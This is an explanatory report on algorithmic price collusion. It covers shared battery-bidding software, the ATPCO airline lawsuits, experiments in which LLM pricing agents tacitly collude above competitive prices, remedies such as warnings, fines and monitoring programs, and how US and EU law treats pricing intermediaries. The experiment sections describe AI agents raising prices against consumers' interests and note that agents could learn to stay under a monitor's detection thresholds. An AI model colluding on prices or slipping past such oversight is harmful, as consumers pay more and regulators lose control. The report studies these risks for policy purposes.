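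Shared forecasts can cost consumers money even if every battery's software works only for its owner. When one provider's forecast drives most of the batteries, its prediction of a shortage isn't diluted by other forecasts. In Eschenbaum's model, the average price stays the same but prices swing more. Suppose consumers buy 12 units at 120 in a scarce hour and 8 units at 80 in a normal hour, for a total of 2,080. If the prices become 140 and 60, the average is still 100, but consumers pay 2,160 because they buy more when the price is high.

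### Holding back to protect a rival's price

Correlated bids therefore can't show whether the software puts rivals' profits ahead of its own client's. To test this, Eschenbaum looked for batteries that held back energy they could have sold at a profit.

Suppose a battery could earn $50 more in an hour by offering extra energy, but doing so would lower the price by $2 per megawatt-hour. Another firm's battery, which runs on the same software, is selling 30 megawatt-hours and would lose $60. Software that maximizes only the first owner's profit would make the offer, but software that gives the other firm's profit full weight would not, because the two firms together would lose $10. If w is the weight on the other firm's profit, as in the example of the two landlords, withholding the extra energy makes sense when 50 − 60w is zero or less, so w must be at least about 0.83.

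Eschenbaum ran this kind of calculation on 15,882 real cases from evening hours, when batteries have the most influence on prices. For each, he moved 10, 25 or 50 per cent of the energy offered just above the market price down to that price. He recalculated the market outcome with a program that reproduces the operator's official prices to within five cents in a typical interval. He also estimated what the energy would have been worth later that evening, since saving it for a higher-priced hour is a legitimate reason not to sell.

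When a provider controlled between about 30 and 70 per cent of the battery capacity on offer near the market price, the best-fitting weight was at least 0.75 and mostly 1, so the batteries behaved as though the software maximised its clients' joint profits. On average, 2.2 firms owned the provider's batteries in these intervals, and a regulator who looked only at ownership would have counted those firms as competitors. Eschenbaum found no sign of joint profit maximisation below 30 per cent, and above 70 per cent he had too few cases with several owners to tell.

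The test measures how much better joint profits explain the bids, and the improvement seems to have been less than a third. Much of the holding back that looks unprofitable must therefore have other causes, including errors in estimating the value of stored energy.

If a single owner had offered the energy instead, the price would have fallen by 1.28 Australian dollars per megawatt-hour in the median case, and by more than 6 dollars in the top tenth of cases. Eschenbaum puts the cost to consumers at about $5.5 million a year, $3.1 million of it from Tesla's software and $2.4 million from Fluence's. This is far less than the $1.26 billion a year that Calder-Wang and Kim estimated for US rents. Eschenbaum's estimate is probably too low, because it changes one owner's bids at a time and leaves out six days of extreme prices. The cost should also grow with the number of batteries, which make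 up 46 per cent of the projects waiting to connect to the grid.

### Could it just be local scarcity?

The table rules out much of local scarcity as an explanation for similar bids. Batteries in the same region face the same heatwaves and sunset, so they could bid alike without shared software. But if local scarcity drove the pattern, neighbours with different providers should bid about as similarly as neighbours with the same provider. Their bid levels were less similar, and the timing of their bids was hardly similar at all. Local scarcity does seem to matter in combination with shared software, since same-provider batteries bid most alike when they were also in the same region.

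Scarcity might also explain why the batteries held back. A fall in price reduces revenue for every battery selling at the time, so a battery that bids cautiously can appear to protect whichever group a researcher picks. Eschenbaum therefore compared the real group with 500 groups of nearby batteries that used other providers, each matched to it in number and capacity. None explained the bids as well as the real group did.

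He also considered whether owners had hidden costs, such as battery wear, that made selling less attractive than it looked. To explain the results, these costs would have had to be at least $16 per megawatt-hour for Tesla and between $8 and $28 for Fluence. In two of the four ranges of market share he tested, no hidden cost could explain Tesla's results. Eschenbaum's benchmark for a plausible hidden cost is $11, so hidden costs could explain Fluence's weakest result and perhaps one other.

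A shared mistake is harder to rule out. If one provider's software overvalued stored energy on certain evenings, all its batteries would hold back at the same time, and each would appear to protect the others. The 30 per cent threshold is weak evidence against this explanation, because a flaw in the software should affect small providers as well as large ones. Nobody outside the companies has seen the code, so the study can't show whether anyone designed the programs to count other clients' profits.

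### Airlines that share data but not a pricing program

Kalibrate and the autobidders set prices or write bids for their clients. The Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATPCO), which airlines own and have long used to distribute their published fares, is a hub accused only of supplying data. *Airlines Sued Over Shared Fare Data Through ATPCO* (Levine, 2026) describes two proposed class actions that ticket buyers filed over ATPCO in November 2026. One, filed in Virginia on 3 November, names American, Delta, Southwest, Alaska and JetBlue. The other, filed in Seattle the next day, adds United and Hawaiian.

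The complaints object to the sharing of private data, not published fares. They allege that the airlines began pooling records of what travellers search for and what each airline offers in reply, including unpublished personalised prices. In July 2023 ATPCO announced a service for analysing such data together, and in December it bought 3Victors, which collects the data directly from airlines' systems. According to the complaints, 3Victors told airlines that "the more you contribute, the more you receive." Its PriceEye dashboard allegedly flags fares that differ from competitors' and ranks them by how much revenue is at stake.

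Each airline still sets its own fares, so no part of the hub takes a rival's profit into account. The plaintiffs argue instead that faster detection makes price cuts pointless. In the two-landlord example, a seller who undercuts the joint-profit price gains 6.25 a day until the rival notices. Both then fall back to the competitive price, and each earns about 5.6 a day less than at the joint-profit price. If the rival takes 30 days to notice, about 34 days of low prices wipe out the gain, compared with little more than one day if the rival notices after a day.

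The alleged pool would expose airlines' personalised discounts to their rivals. Steve Berman, a lawyer for the Seattle plaintiffs, says any airline on a route can see a rival's offer and match it, according to MyNorthwest's *‘We’re estimating between 10 and 20%’* (2026). Competitors also match low fares normally, and doing so saves passengers money that day. The harm would come from fare cuts that airlines never made because they expected rivals to match them at once, and those leave no record.

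The figures offered so far do not isolate that harm. Berman estimates that fares are 10 to 20 per cent too high. According to the Virginia complaint, the average one-way fare on 693 US routes rose 30.7 per cent between early 2022 and early 2026, from $198.71 to $259.66. But the complaint says the alleged scheme began by July 2023, so some of the rise may have come earlier, and in early 2022 air travel was still recovering from the pandemic.

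The Justice Department sued ATPCO and eight airlines in 1992, alleging that they used the fare system to signal and negotiate fare increases. The case ended in court-approved settlements that limited what the airlines could share, but both complaints say the settlements expired in 2003 and 2004. When Levine described the new cases on 7 November, the defendants had not yet answered and no judge had ruled.

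## Language models that set prices

In most of the pricing cases so far, a company stood between the rivals, even if it only supplied data, as ATPCO allegedly did. Language models might make that company unnecessary, because competing sellers can each have their own AI agent set prices. Delta Air Lines has announced that generative AI determines some of its domestic fares, as Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*.

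Economists call it autonomous algorithmic collusion when programs come to charge more than the competitive price, though nobody designed them to and they can communicate only through the prices they set. If AI agents do this readily, breaking up a hub may not lower prices. A matchmaker that supplies agents to every rival might also raise prices without pooling any data, just because the agents are alike.

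### Why undercutting may not pay

In the RealPage example, each landlord earns 44.4 a period when they compete and 50 when both charge the joint-profit price of 10. A landlord who undercuts the other earns 56.25 a period until the other reacts. If they meet every period, each can punish the other for undercutting. One simple rule is to charge 10 as long as the rival does, and to return to the competitive price for good once the rival charges less.

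Let d be what a dollar of next period's profit is worth to a landlord today. Economists call d the discount factor, and a landlord with a high d is patient. Colluding for ever is worth 50/(1 − d). Undercutting is worth 56.25 now and 44.4 in every later period, or 56.25 + 44.4d/(1 − d). Colluding is worth at least as much when

d ≥ (56.25 − 50)/(56.25 − 44.4) ≈ 0.53

A smaller price rise takes less patience to sustain. If both charge 8, each earns 48, and the most either can earn by undercutting is 49, at a price of 7. The threshold falls to (49 − 48)/(49 − 44.4), or about 0.22.

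As in the airline cases, it also matters whether the rival notices a price cut. In the model of Keppo and colleagues, the threshold is 6.25/(6.25 + 5.6m), where m is the probability that the rival detects the cut. That is 0.53 if the rival always notices, 0.69 if it notices half the time and 0.92 if it notices one time in ten.

Real firms are usually patient enough to sustain high prices. A firm that changes its prices daily and discounts money at 10 per cent a year values tomorrow's profit at about 0.9997 of today's. The formula shows that high prices can last, but not that rivals will reach them. Two landlords who always charge 6.67 are also in equilibrium, since neither gains by changing alone. To do better without talking, they have to find the same higher price and expect each other to keep charging it.

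### From trial and error to GPT-4

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that simple pricing programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. The programs used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of how much it expects to earn in the long run from each possible price, given the prices both sellers charged last time. It usually picks the price with the highest entry, sometimes tries a random one, and updates that price's entry based on the result. Undercutting led to a limited period of low prices, after which prices gradually rose again. The result held when sellers had different costs and when the number of sellers changed.

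Q-learning takes a long time, though. Keppo and colleagues counted their programs' training as finished only when no program had changed its preferred prices for 100,000 rounds. A shop that changed its prices hourly would need more than eleven years to get through that many rounds. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) also reports that some researchers argue the high prices come from too little experimenting, not from strategy.

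Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2025, first released in 2024), Fish, Shorrer and Gonczarowski had two copies of GPT-4 set prices against each other for 300 rounds. Each copy was given both sellers' recent prices, its own sales and profit, and the notes it had written in the previous round, but not the demand formula. With a unit cost of 1, the competitive price in this market is 1.47 and the price that maximises joint profit is 1.92.

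Fish and colleagues tried two sets of instructions, and neither mentioned collusion. One told the agent not to take actions that undermine profitability, and the other pointed out that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level with both, and clearly higher with the first. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and got a similar but weaker result. With the first instructions, 76 per cent of runs ended above the competitive price. With the second, the average price was below the competitive price.

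The agents' notes often mentioned avoiding a price war. To test whether this mattered, Fish and colleagues rewound finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with text expressing concern about a price war, and restarted. Prices rose significantly. But the agents punished price cuts only mildly. By the estimates that Garra quotes, when one GPT-4 agent charged 10 cents less, the other charged about 1 cent less in the next round. So the expectation of a price war seems to have kept prices up more than any real price war did.

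### What weakens the agents' collusion

Keppo and colleagues tested whether high prices persist when the sellers' agents differ. They ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a freely available reasoning model, in the same market for up to 1,000 rounds, ten times per set-up. They instructed patient agents to value next round's profit at 0.95 of this round's, and "myopic" agents to consider only the current round.

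| Two sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| Both myopic | 1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one myopic | 1.62 | 10% |
| Only one sees the other's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Larger and smaller version of the model | 1.78 | 21% |
| Language model and Q-learning program, still learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| Language model and Q-learning program, no longer learning | 1.51 | 2% |

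Unequal patience cut the price rise by about half, but prices still stayed 10 per cent above the competitive level. The test is extreme, because hardly any firm ignores next week's profit entirely.

Unequal access to data had a larger effect. In a typical run, the agent that could not see its rival's prices stayed at 1.60 and did not respond when the rival tried charging more. The rival then settled just below it, at 1.55. Keppo and colleagues see this as supporting the RealPage settlement's limits on data. The support is indirect because they did not test a market in which neither agent sees the other's prices, and because they hid ordinary prices, whereas the settlement restricts data from private leases and leaves advertised rents open to everyone.

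The Q-learning program kept jumping between prices, which made it hard for its partner to hold a price, and those pairs never settled. A difference in model size had little effect on the outcome. The smaller model eventually followed the larger one's price, though this took 458 rounds on average, compared with 195 for two equal models.

Adding sellers made it harder to keep prices up, but by less than the published percentages suggest. Three sellers charged 2.00 on average, four charged 1.63 and five charged about 1.51. Keppo and colleagues compare all of these with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, and so report prices 36, 11 and 3 per cent above the competitive level. But the competitive price falls as sellers are added. The same demand formula gives about 1.37 for three sellers, 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five, so prices were about 46, 23 and 15 per cent above the competitive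 level. Three sellers charged exactly the joint-profit price for their market. With five sellers, prices never stabilised within 1,000 rounds, and the 1.51 is an average of the lowest price at the end of each run, so buyers who did not find the cheapest seller paid more.

A stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, set higher prices. Two patient agents charged 2.31, which is 57 per cent above the competitive price. Unequal patience reduced the markup to 36 per cent and unequal data reduced it to 42 per cent, both smaller effects than with the DeepSeek model. But 2.31 is also well above the joint-profit price, so the sellers gained little. By the demand formula, each earned about 0.24 a round, compared with 0.22 under competition and 0.34 at the joint-profit price.

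### Does it matter if rivals use the same model?

Lee tested this most directly, using the cheapest current models from four companies: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Each market had four sellers and ran for 200 rounds, and Lee repeated each combination 20 times. The index in the table is 0 when sellers earn the competitive profit and 1 when they earn the joint maximum. The competitive price is 1.33, and the price that maximizes joint profit is 2.05.

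| Sellers | Profit index | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 |

The best evidence that similarity helps collusion is that the market with one of each model was close to competitive, while the four single-model markets had an average score of 0.40. But the mixed markets together averaged 0.31, which is not significantly below 0.40, and the mixture of Gemini and Claude colluded more than either did alone. GPT's score was negative because its prices drifted so high that many customers stopped buying, not because it competed.

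Copies of a model do have the obvious advantage of starting at the same price. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50, in all 220 cases for each model. Rivals who cannot communicate usually have to search for a common price, but these copies had one before the first sale. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, however, the sellers stayed at 3.00 and earned less than half of what they would have earned under competition.

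Once prices settled, the agents did little to defend them. After round 30, Gemini agents responded to a new undercut by cutting their own price only 22 per cent of the time, and Claude agents 18 per cent. DeepSeek agents in a mixed market could therefore charge about six cents less than Gemini agents and repeatedly earn more. These high prices depend more on habit than on the threat of punishment in the formula, so one aggressive rival could profit by undercutting them. If a matchmaker supplied every seller with the same passive agent, the market would have no such rival.

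*Institutional AI*, by contrast, found slightly more collusion when firms used models from different developers. It studied pairs of firms that choose how much to produce of two goods, and scored how far they divided the goods between them on a scale from 0 to 4. Pairs using different developers' models averaged about 3.2, and pairs using the same model about 3.0. So buying from different developers looks like weak protection by itself. In the experiments of Keppo and colleagues, differences in goals and data weakened collusion more reliably than differences between language models did. A single supplier removes those differences too if it gives all its customers the same instructions and data feed. It would also choose the wording of the instructions, and in Garra's runs, changing a few phrases moved the average price from 1.40 to 1.73.

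### A button that raised prices

*Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of what a common supplier adds. In its experiment, 966 participants built pricing programs on a dashboard like those that Amazon sellers use. Each participant chose a starting price, a rule for when their price was the lower one, and a rule for when it was not. Two programs then played against each other for 50 periods, and the one with the lower price made each sale. Prices could range from 2 to 10, the goods cost nothing to supply, and the competitive price was 2. Each pair played five such games and could revise their programs in between.

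With the plain dashboard, the average price was 3.43. A text that warned against price wars added 0.70. Access to a chatbot that gave neutral advice had no significant effect. The largest rise, 1.85, came from a message explaining that both sellers would do better with a rule that started at 10 and then matched the other seller's price, together with a button that filled in the rule. The button was optional. In this group, 40 per cent of the programs followed some kind of matching rule, compared with 8 per cent with the plain dashboard.

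Hillenbrand and colleagues then played each program from the first game against programs written by people who had used the plain dashboard. The rise from the button shrank from 1.85 to 0.63, though the two figures are not quite comparable because 1.85 is an average over all five games. Still, most of the effect seems to have depended on both sellers having the same button.

When language models designed the programs themselves, prices depended on the model. Llama 3.3 produced lower prices than people did with the plain dashboard. Models with their reasoning mode switched on charged more than most of the human groups, mainly by starting high and matching the rival's price, a rule nobody had suggested to them. In 15 separate pairs where both sides used reasoning models, prices averaged 5.20, about as high as with the button. A mixture of all the models averaged 3.55, close to the prices people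 reached without help.

### Warnings, fines and an extra seller

Garra tested three remedies on DeepSeek-V3.1 agents, using the instructions that had produced the higher prices. Each remedy had only seven runs, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures.

| Remedy | Average price | Fall | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | | 7 of 7 |
| Warning that someone monitors the market | 1.58 | 9% | 6 of 7 |
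| Hidden deduction from profit | 1.51 | 13% | 3 of 7 |
| Third seller with random prices | 1.33 | 23% | 0 of 7 |

The deduction grew with how far above the competitive price a seller had charged, and for how long. The agents did not know about the deduction and saw only that high prices earned less than before. It worked fairly well, but whoever calculates it has to know the competitive price. In the laboratory, a formula gives that price. For US rents, Calder-Wang and Kim had to estimate it from about 15 years of data, and economists can still dispute their estimate.

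The third seller set prices at random around 1.47 and did not try to undercut anyone. Its presence still brought prices below even the new competitive level of 1.38. Part of this is ordinary competition, as Garra acknowledges, and no regulator can order a new shop to open. But the result suggests that agents struggle to hold a price when one seller ignores their signals, as the Q-learning program did in Keppo and colleagues' tests.

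Written bans on collusion gave contradictory results. Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, and the price for two patient sellers fell from 2.31 to 1.04, just above cost. At that price a seller earns about a tenth of the competitive profit, so few firms would add the instruction voluntarily. Outsiders could hardly check whether they had. In *Institutional AI*, a ban had no reliable effect. Severe market division occurred in 50 per cent of runs without the ban and 44 per cent with it, and GPT-5 Mini divided the market more when the ban was in place. The type of market may explain the difference. In that experiment each firm could make one of the goods more cheaply, so an agent that specialised could have been following its cost advantage, and a general ban on collusion may not have seemed to apply.

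Fines worked much better there. A program with no language model in it watched the firms' output and market shares every round. It first warned a firm, then took between 35 and 100 per cent of the round's profit, and could then suspend the firm. Severe division fell to 5.6 per cent of runs. To deter collusion, the chance of a penalty times its size must be at least the gain from colluding. The two landlords each gain about 5.6 a period from colluding. If an authority catches them one time in ten, the fine has to be at least 56, which is more than a period's profit from colluding.

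The result has two weaknesses. First, the program issued 427 fines in 90 runs, so the agents kept offending, and much of the effect came from constant monitoring of every firm. Second, the program detected collusion with the same kinds of measure that the researchers used to judge success, namely how concentrated and specialised production was. Agents that learned to stay below its thresholds would therefore appear to have stopped colluding even if they had found another way to keep profits high. The researchers do not report how far prices fell, and the fines account for some of the 16 per cent drop in total profit.

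### How far this carries over to real markets

These markets may be too simple to represent real ones. They have two to five sellers, demand that follows one fixed formula, and prices that nearly everyone can see. Some of these simplifications matter less than they seem to. Many real markets are also small, such as the pairs of German petrol stations whose margins rose when both adopted pricing software. Fish and colleagues also report that their result held under random changes in demand and differences between the sellers.

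Hidden prices are a more serious difference between the laboratory and real markets. If rivals give private discounts, a seller whose sales fall can't tell a secret price cut from a slow week. It might punish a rival that did nothing, or ignore one that cheated, and either mistake would make high prices harder to keep. A hub with data on every signed lease removes that uncertainty, so the laboratory results are a better guide to a market with a data-pooling hub than to one without.

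In tests by Keppo and colleagues, two agents needed about 195 rounds to settle and four needed 542. At one price change a day, that is about six months and a year and a half, respectively. In that time, costs would move, shops would open or close, and an owner might lose patience and change the instructions. The experiments don't include any of these changes, or the steps a sales platform can take. Keppo and colleagues cite research by Johnson and others, which found that platforms can break up collusion between pricing programs by steering buyers towards cheaper sellers.

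These experiments are also limited because they all used small, cheap or older models rather than the strongest ones available in late 2026. GPT-5-mini and reasoning models set higher prices, which suggests that more capable agents may collude more, but each comparison involves only a few models. Lee expects the ranking of models to go out of date quickly, since developers replace them every few months. A supplier that updated the model used by all the sellers in a town could therefore suddenly change how they compete, much as the Gemini update moved a quarter of the market away from one brand of watch.

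## When the law holds an intermediary responsible

If every shop in a town raises its prices on the same day, whether they broke competition law depends on whether they coordinated, not on how high the prices are. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU bans agreements between companies and also "concerted practices", in which rivals coordinate without a formal agreement. In both places, a shop may still match a rival's price. When this keeps prices high, economists call it tacit collusion and US courts call it conscious parallelism.

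Sethi, in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, gives two reasons why US courts tolerate tacit collusion. Matching prices are weak evidence of collusion, because rivals whose costs rise together will raise prices together even if they never collude. A court also has no good remedy, since it would have to set prices itself or stop firms from advertising theirs. The pricing agents in the laboratory experiments kept prices high just by watching each other, which the law allows people to do.

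A hub makes the line harder to draw, because each seller signs an ordinary contract with the hub and the rivals never meet. US courts treat a hub-and-spoke conspiracy as a bundle of agreements, some between the hub and each spoke and one, called the rim, between the spokes. If the wheat growers each bought the selling program for their own reasons, there would be no rim, but there probably would be one if each held grain back because the program's maker had promised that the neighbours would too. The rim matters most because courts condemn price-fixing between rivals without asking what harm it did, while they usually weigh the effects of a contract with a supplier case by case.

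The rim, the agreement among the competitors themselves, is especially hard to find when the hub sells pricing software. Harrington (2026), in *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel*, points out that a manufacturer has little reason to get closely involved in its retailers' prices, so such involvement looks suspicious. Clients pay a pricing company to discuss prices with them, so the same contact looks less suspicious. A pricing company would also run a cartel better than a manufacturer could, because it sees what each client really charges and can threaten to withdraw its service from anyone who undercuts.

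### A consultancy that never sold the product

From 1993 to 2000, AC-Treuhand, a consultancy in Zurich, helped producers run cartels in two kinds of heat stabiliser, which are additives that protect plastics from heat. It organised and took part in their meetings, collected their sales figures, offered to mediate when they quarrelled, and charged for its work. The European Commission fined it €174,000 for each cartel, although it did not make or sell heat stabilisers itself.

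AC-Treuhand argued that Article 101 did not apply to it because it was not a member of the cartel. It did not trade in stabilisers or any neighbouring market, and it had not given up any of its own freedom to compete. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the argument in *AC-Treuhand v Commission* (2015). It reasoned that the wording of Article 101 does not limit the ban to companies in the affected market, and that such a limit would leave the authorities unable to stop a company that actively helped a cartel from outside.

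To hold a company liable, the Commission has to show that the company meant to contribute to the participants' common aims, and that it either knew what the others were doing or could reasonably have foreseen it and accepted the risk. So a hub can break the law without competing with anyone. But the stabiliser producers had plainly agreed with one another, so the ruling is of little help where the agreement itself is in doubt.

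### A message in a booking system

In August 2009 the director of Eturas, a Lithuanian company that ran an online booking system for travel agencies, emailed at least one agency asking it to vote on reducing online discounts. Two days later, at 12:20 pm, the system's administrator told agencies through its internal mailbox that from 2 pm the system would automatically reduce any discount above 3 per cent to 3 per cent. The message said this would help to "normalise the conditions of competition". Agencies could still give bigger discounts, but only by taking extra technical steps.

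Lithuania's competition authority found that Eturas and 30 agencies had taken part in a concerted practice, and fined them all except the agency that had reported it. It reasoned that each silent agency could assume the others would also keep to 3 per cent. Some agencies replied that they had never read the message, because the system brought in so little of their business.

The EU court's judgment, reproduced in EU Law Radar's *Case C-74/14, Eturas*, separates knowing about the cap from taking part in it. Given the presumption of innocence, sending the message did not prove that an agency knew. An authority could presume knowledge from other "objective and consistent" evidence, but the agency had to have a realistic chance to rebut the presumption, for instance by proving that it never opened that part of the mailbox.

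If an agency knew of the message, the court could presume that it took part unless it had publicly distanced itself, reported the cap to the authorities or regularly given discounts above 3 per cent. Unlike participants in a cartel meeting, the agencies did not know who else had received the message, so a clear objection to the administrator could be enough. The cap in the software did not by itself show that any agency had agreed to it.

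Lithuania's Supreme Administrative Court then held liable only the agencies that knew of the cap and did not oppose it, as Lawrance and Linsner (2017) describe in *Eturas*. It cleared those that knew and objected, and those for which the evidence of knowledge was too weak. The silence of agencies that had read the message therefore served as the rim, though none of them had spoken to another. The rule gives companies some reason not to read their messages, but Lawrance and Linsner warn that deliberately looking away might not protect them. Some of these agencies admitted knowledge, and the case left unclear what evidence is enough when nobody does.

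### Hotels in Las Vegas and Atlantic City

Several hotels on the Las Vegas Strip used pricing software now owned by Cendyn. It recommended room rates at least once a day, using each hotel's private booking data and its competitors' public prices. Guests sued, saying that the hotels charged too much as a result. On 15 August 2025 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, ruled against the guests in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*.

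The guests first claimed that the hotels had agreed with one another to use the software and follow its prices, but they dropped that claim on appeal. The case therefore no longer included an alleged rim, which would have been hard to show anyway because the hotels started using the software years apart. Caesars started in 2004, Wynn in 2008, and others as late as 2014. The remaining claim was that the separate licences had together raised prices.

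The court accepted that a software licence is an agreement, but the guests also had to show that it restrained competition for hotel rooms. The court compared Cendyn to a research firm that tells many hotels that guests like to sleep late after a night at the casino. The hotels might all start charging extra for a late check-out, but they would compete just as hard for guests. The licences also did not limit what the hotels could do. Hotels were free to reject a recommendation and to use other software, although Cendyn had advertised that hotels accepted its prices 90 per cent of the time. The court also found no harm in the combined effect of many harmless contracts.

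The comparison works if the software looks only at its own client's profit, but not if it also counts the rivals' profits. In the two-landlord example, a program that gives the rival's profit half weight recommends 8 to both landlords, although each would have chosen 6.67 with the same information. The court is right that a landlord could then earn more by charging less, but a landlord who trusts the program may never find that out. Nothing in the opinion suggests that Cendyn's program worked this way.

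The case depended largely on the guests not alleging that Cendyn pooled the hotels' private data or used one hotel's data to advise another. The court noted that its analysis might change if Cendyn had shared such data. It also left open whether a firm restrains trade by giving an outsider binding control of its prices. In October 2025, the American Antitrust Institute asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling stood, and Sethi notes that the Supreme Court declined to review it.

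A different appeals court, the Third Circuit, then revived a very similar lawsuit over the same software. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc*, visitors to Atlantic City had sued six casino-hotels, and a trial judge had dismissed the case after finding that they had not alleged that Cendyn pooled the hotels' data. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the Third Circuit found on 29 July 2026 that the visitors had alleged that the software processes each hotel's private data "along with" its competitors' data. Together with the other allegations, this made an agreement between the hotels plausible enough for the case to continue. MLex's *Atlantic City hotel operators must face US antitrust case, appeals court rules* (2026) reports that the court still accepted that a hotel can have independent reasons to use pricing software.

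A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit Reverses Dismissal Of Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Atlantic City Casino-Hotels* (2026) describes the case as back with the trial court on 1 September. The visitors still have to prove their allegations. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026) write in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels* that the ruling may lead to Supreme Court review. But the two appeals courts disagree less than their results suggest. The Third Circuit considered allegations of both an agreement between hotels and pooling, and the Ninth Circuit had neither before it.

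Harrington doubts that pooling data is strong evidence of an agreement among rivals. Plaintiffs often argue that no landlord or hotel would give its private data to a shared program unless it knew that its rivals would too. Harrington replies that a client gets back only recommended prices, from which it could hardly work out a rival's figures. A hotel might also gain from sending its data even if no competitor did, because the software company is better at using data than the hotel. This is a good reason not to treat pooling as proof of a rim. But courts may still be right to worry about pooling, because the model of Aleksenko and Miklos-Thal shows that it can raise prices whether or not anyone agreed to it.

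The US antitrust agencies have argued for a broader view of agreement. According to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025), the agencies say a company can invite rivals to act together, and the rivals can accept just by signing up with it. On this theory, the rivals need not agree with each other directly or charge the same final prices. The Justice Department also made this argument to the Ninth Circuit, which did not have to decide it because the guests had dropped their claim about the hotels.

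### New laws in California and New York

The California Legislature's *AB 325* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, applies to every industry, and drivers are using it against Kalibrate and the petrol chains. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method, shared by at least two persons, that draws on competitors' data to "recommend, align, stabilize, set, or otherwise influence" prices or other commercial terms. The law makes it unlawful "to use or distribute a common pricing algorithm as part of a contract", combination or conspiracy that restrains trade, or to use or distribute one "if the person coerces another person to set or adopt a recommended price".

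The definition is very wide, covering public prices as well as private data, but the bans are much narrower because each requires more than shared software. Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* (2025) suggests that the law may add little to what the state's existing antitrust statute, the Cartwright Act, already covered. Lawmakers dropped an earlier draft's ban on algorithms that rely on competitors' private data, which Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025) interprets as a sign that they feared chilling innovation. The coercion ban may prove more useful, but the law does not define "coerces". A provider that cuts off clients for rejecting its prices would probably be coercing them. It is less clear whether a provider coerces clients by merely making rejection slow, as the government alleged RealPage did.

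AB 325 also makes it easier to start a lawsuit. A complaint has to make a conspiracy plausible, but it no longer has to include facts "tending to exclude the possibility of independent action". This applies to all claims under the Cartwright Act, not just those about software. For plaintiffs who can't see the code until a court orders the company to hand it over, the easier standard for complaints may matter more than any new ban. A companion law raised the maximum criminal penalty for companies to $6 million, according to Alston & Bird (2025).

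New York went further, but only for housing. Its rent law took effect on 15 December 2025, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New York's Prohibition on Algorithmic Rental Pricing Programs Goes Into Effect* (2025) reports. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) turns on whether a program performs a "coordinating function", which has three parts:

1. It collects rents, supply levels or lease end dates from two or more owners or managers who do not belong to the same company.
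2. It processes that information by computer, which includes training an algorithm on it.
3. It recommends rents, renewal terms, occupancy levels or other lease terms.

The statute treats a landlord who sets rents on such a program's recommendations "knowingly or with reckless disregard" as having made an unlawful agreement. The tenant does not have to prove the rim of a hub-and-spoke cartel, which here would be an agreement between the landlord and another landlord. The provider is liable if, with the same state of mind, it facilitates an agreement between landlords not to compete, including by licensing such a program.

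RealPage's federal decree lets it train models on private lease data that is at least 12 months old, but the definition in New York's law covers "historical or contemporaneous" prices, with no exception for old data. A program that complies with the decree could therefore still be unlawful for a landlord in Brooklyn to use.

### Ten driving schools and one model

Suppose ten driving schools in a town each hire an AI agent from the same company to set their lesson prices. Each agent sees its own school's bookings and costs and the other schools' advertised prices. The company doesn't pool the schools' data, but every agent runs on the same model with the same default instructions. Nobody suggests raising prices. Over a year, lessons go from $50 to $60 although costs have not changed. Such a rise is possible. In Lee's experiment, four sellers using the same Claude model got most of the way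 from the competitive price to the price that maximizes joint profit.

| Rule | What a claimant needs | The driving schools |
|---|---|---|
| Gibson (US) | A contract that restrains competition | Separate licences and no shared data |
| Cornish-Adebiyi (US) | Facts that make an agreement between rivals plausible, such as joint processing of private data | The company keeps the records apart |
| AC-Treuhand (EU) | A cartel, and a helper that knew of it or took the risk | No cartel to help |
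| Eturas (EU) | A restriction that the schools knew of and did not oppose | No announcement |
| AB 325 (California) | A common pricing algorithm, plus a conspiracy or coercion | A common algorithm, but neither of the others |
| New York's rent law | Software that collects data from several landlords and recommends rents | Not housing |

So the company and the schools would probably escape liability under every rule, although learners pay 20 per cent more. Small changes to the facts could alter that. If the company messaged all the schools that its agents would no longer go below $55, schools that read the message and kept quiet would be in much the same position as the Lithuanian agencies. If its salespeople told each school that the service works best when all the others join, the US agencies could treat that as an invitation.

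The agents also set prices directly, whereas Cendyn's software normally recommended them. This raises a question the Ninth Circuit left open, which is whether handing over binding control of prices restrains trade by itself. If the schools can switch the agent off or change its price at any time, a court might well decide that the control isn't binding.

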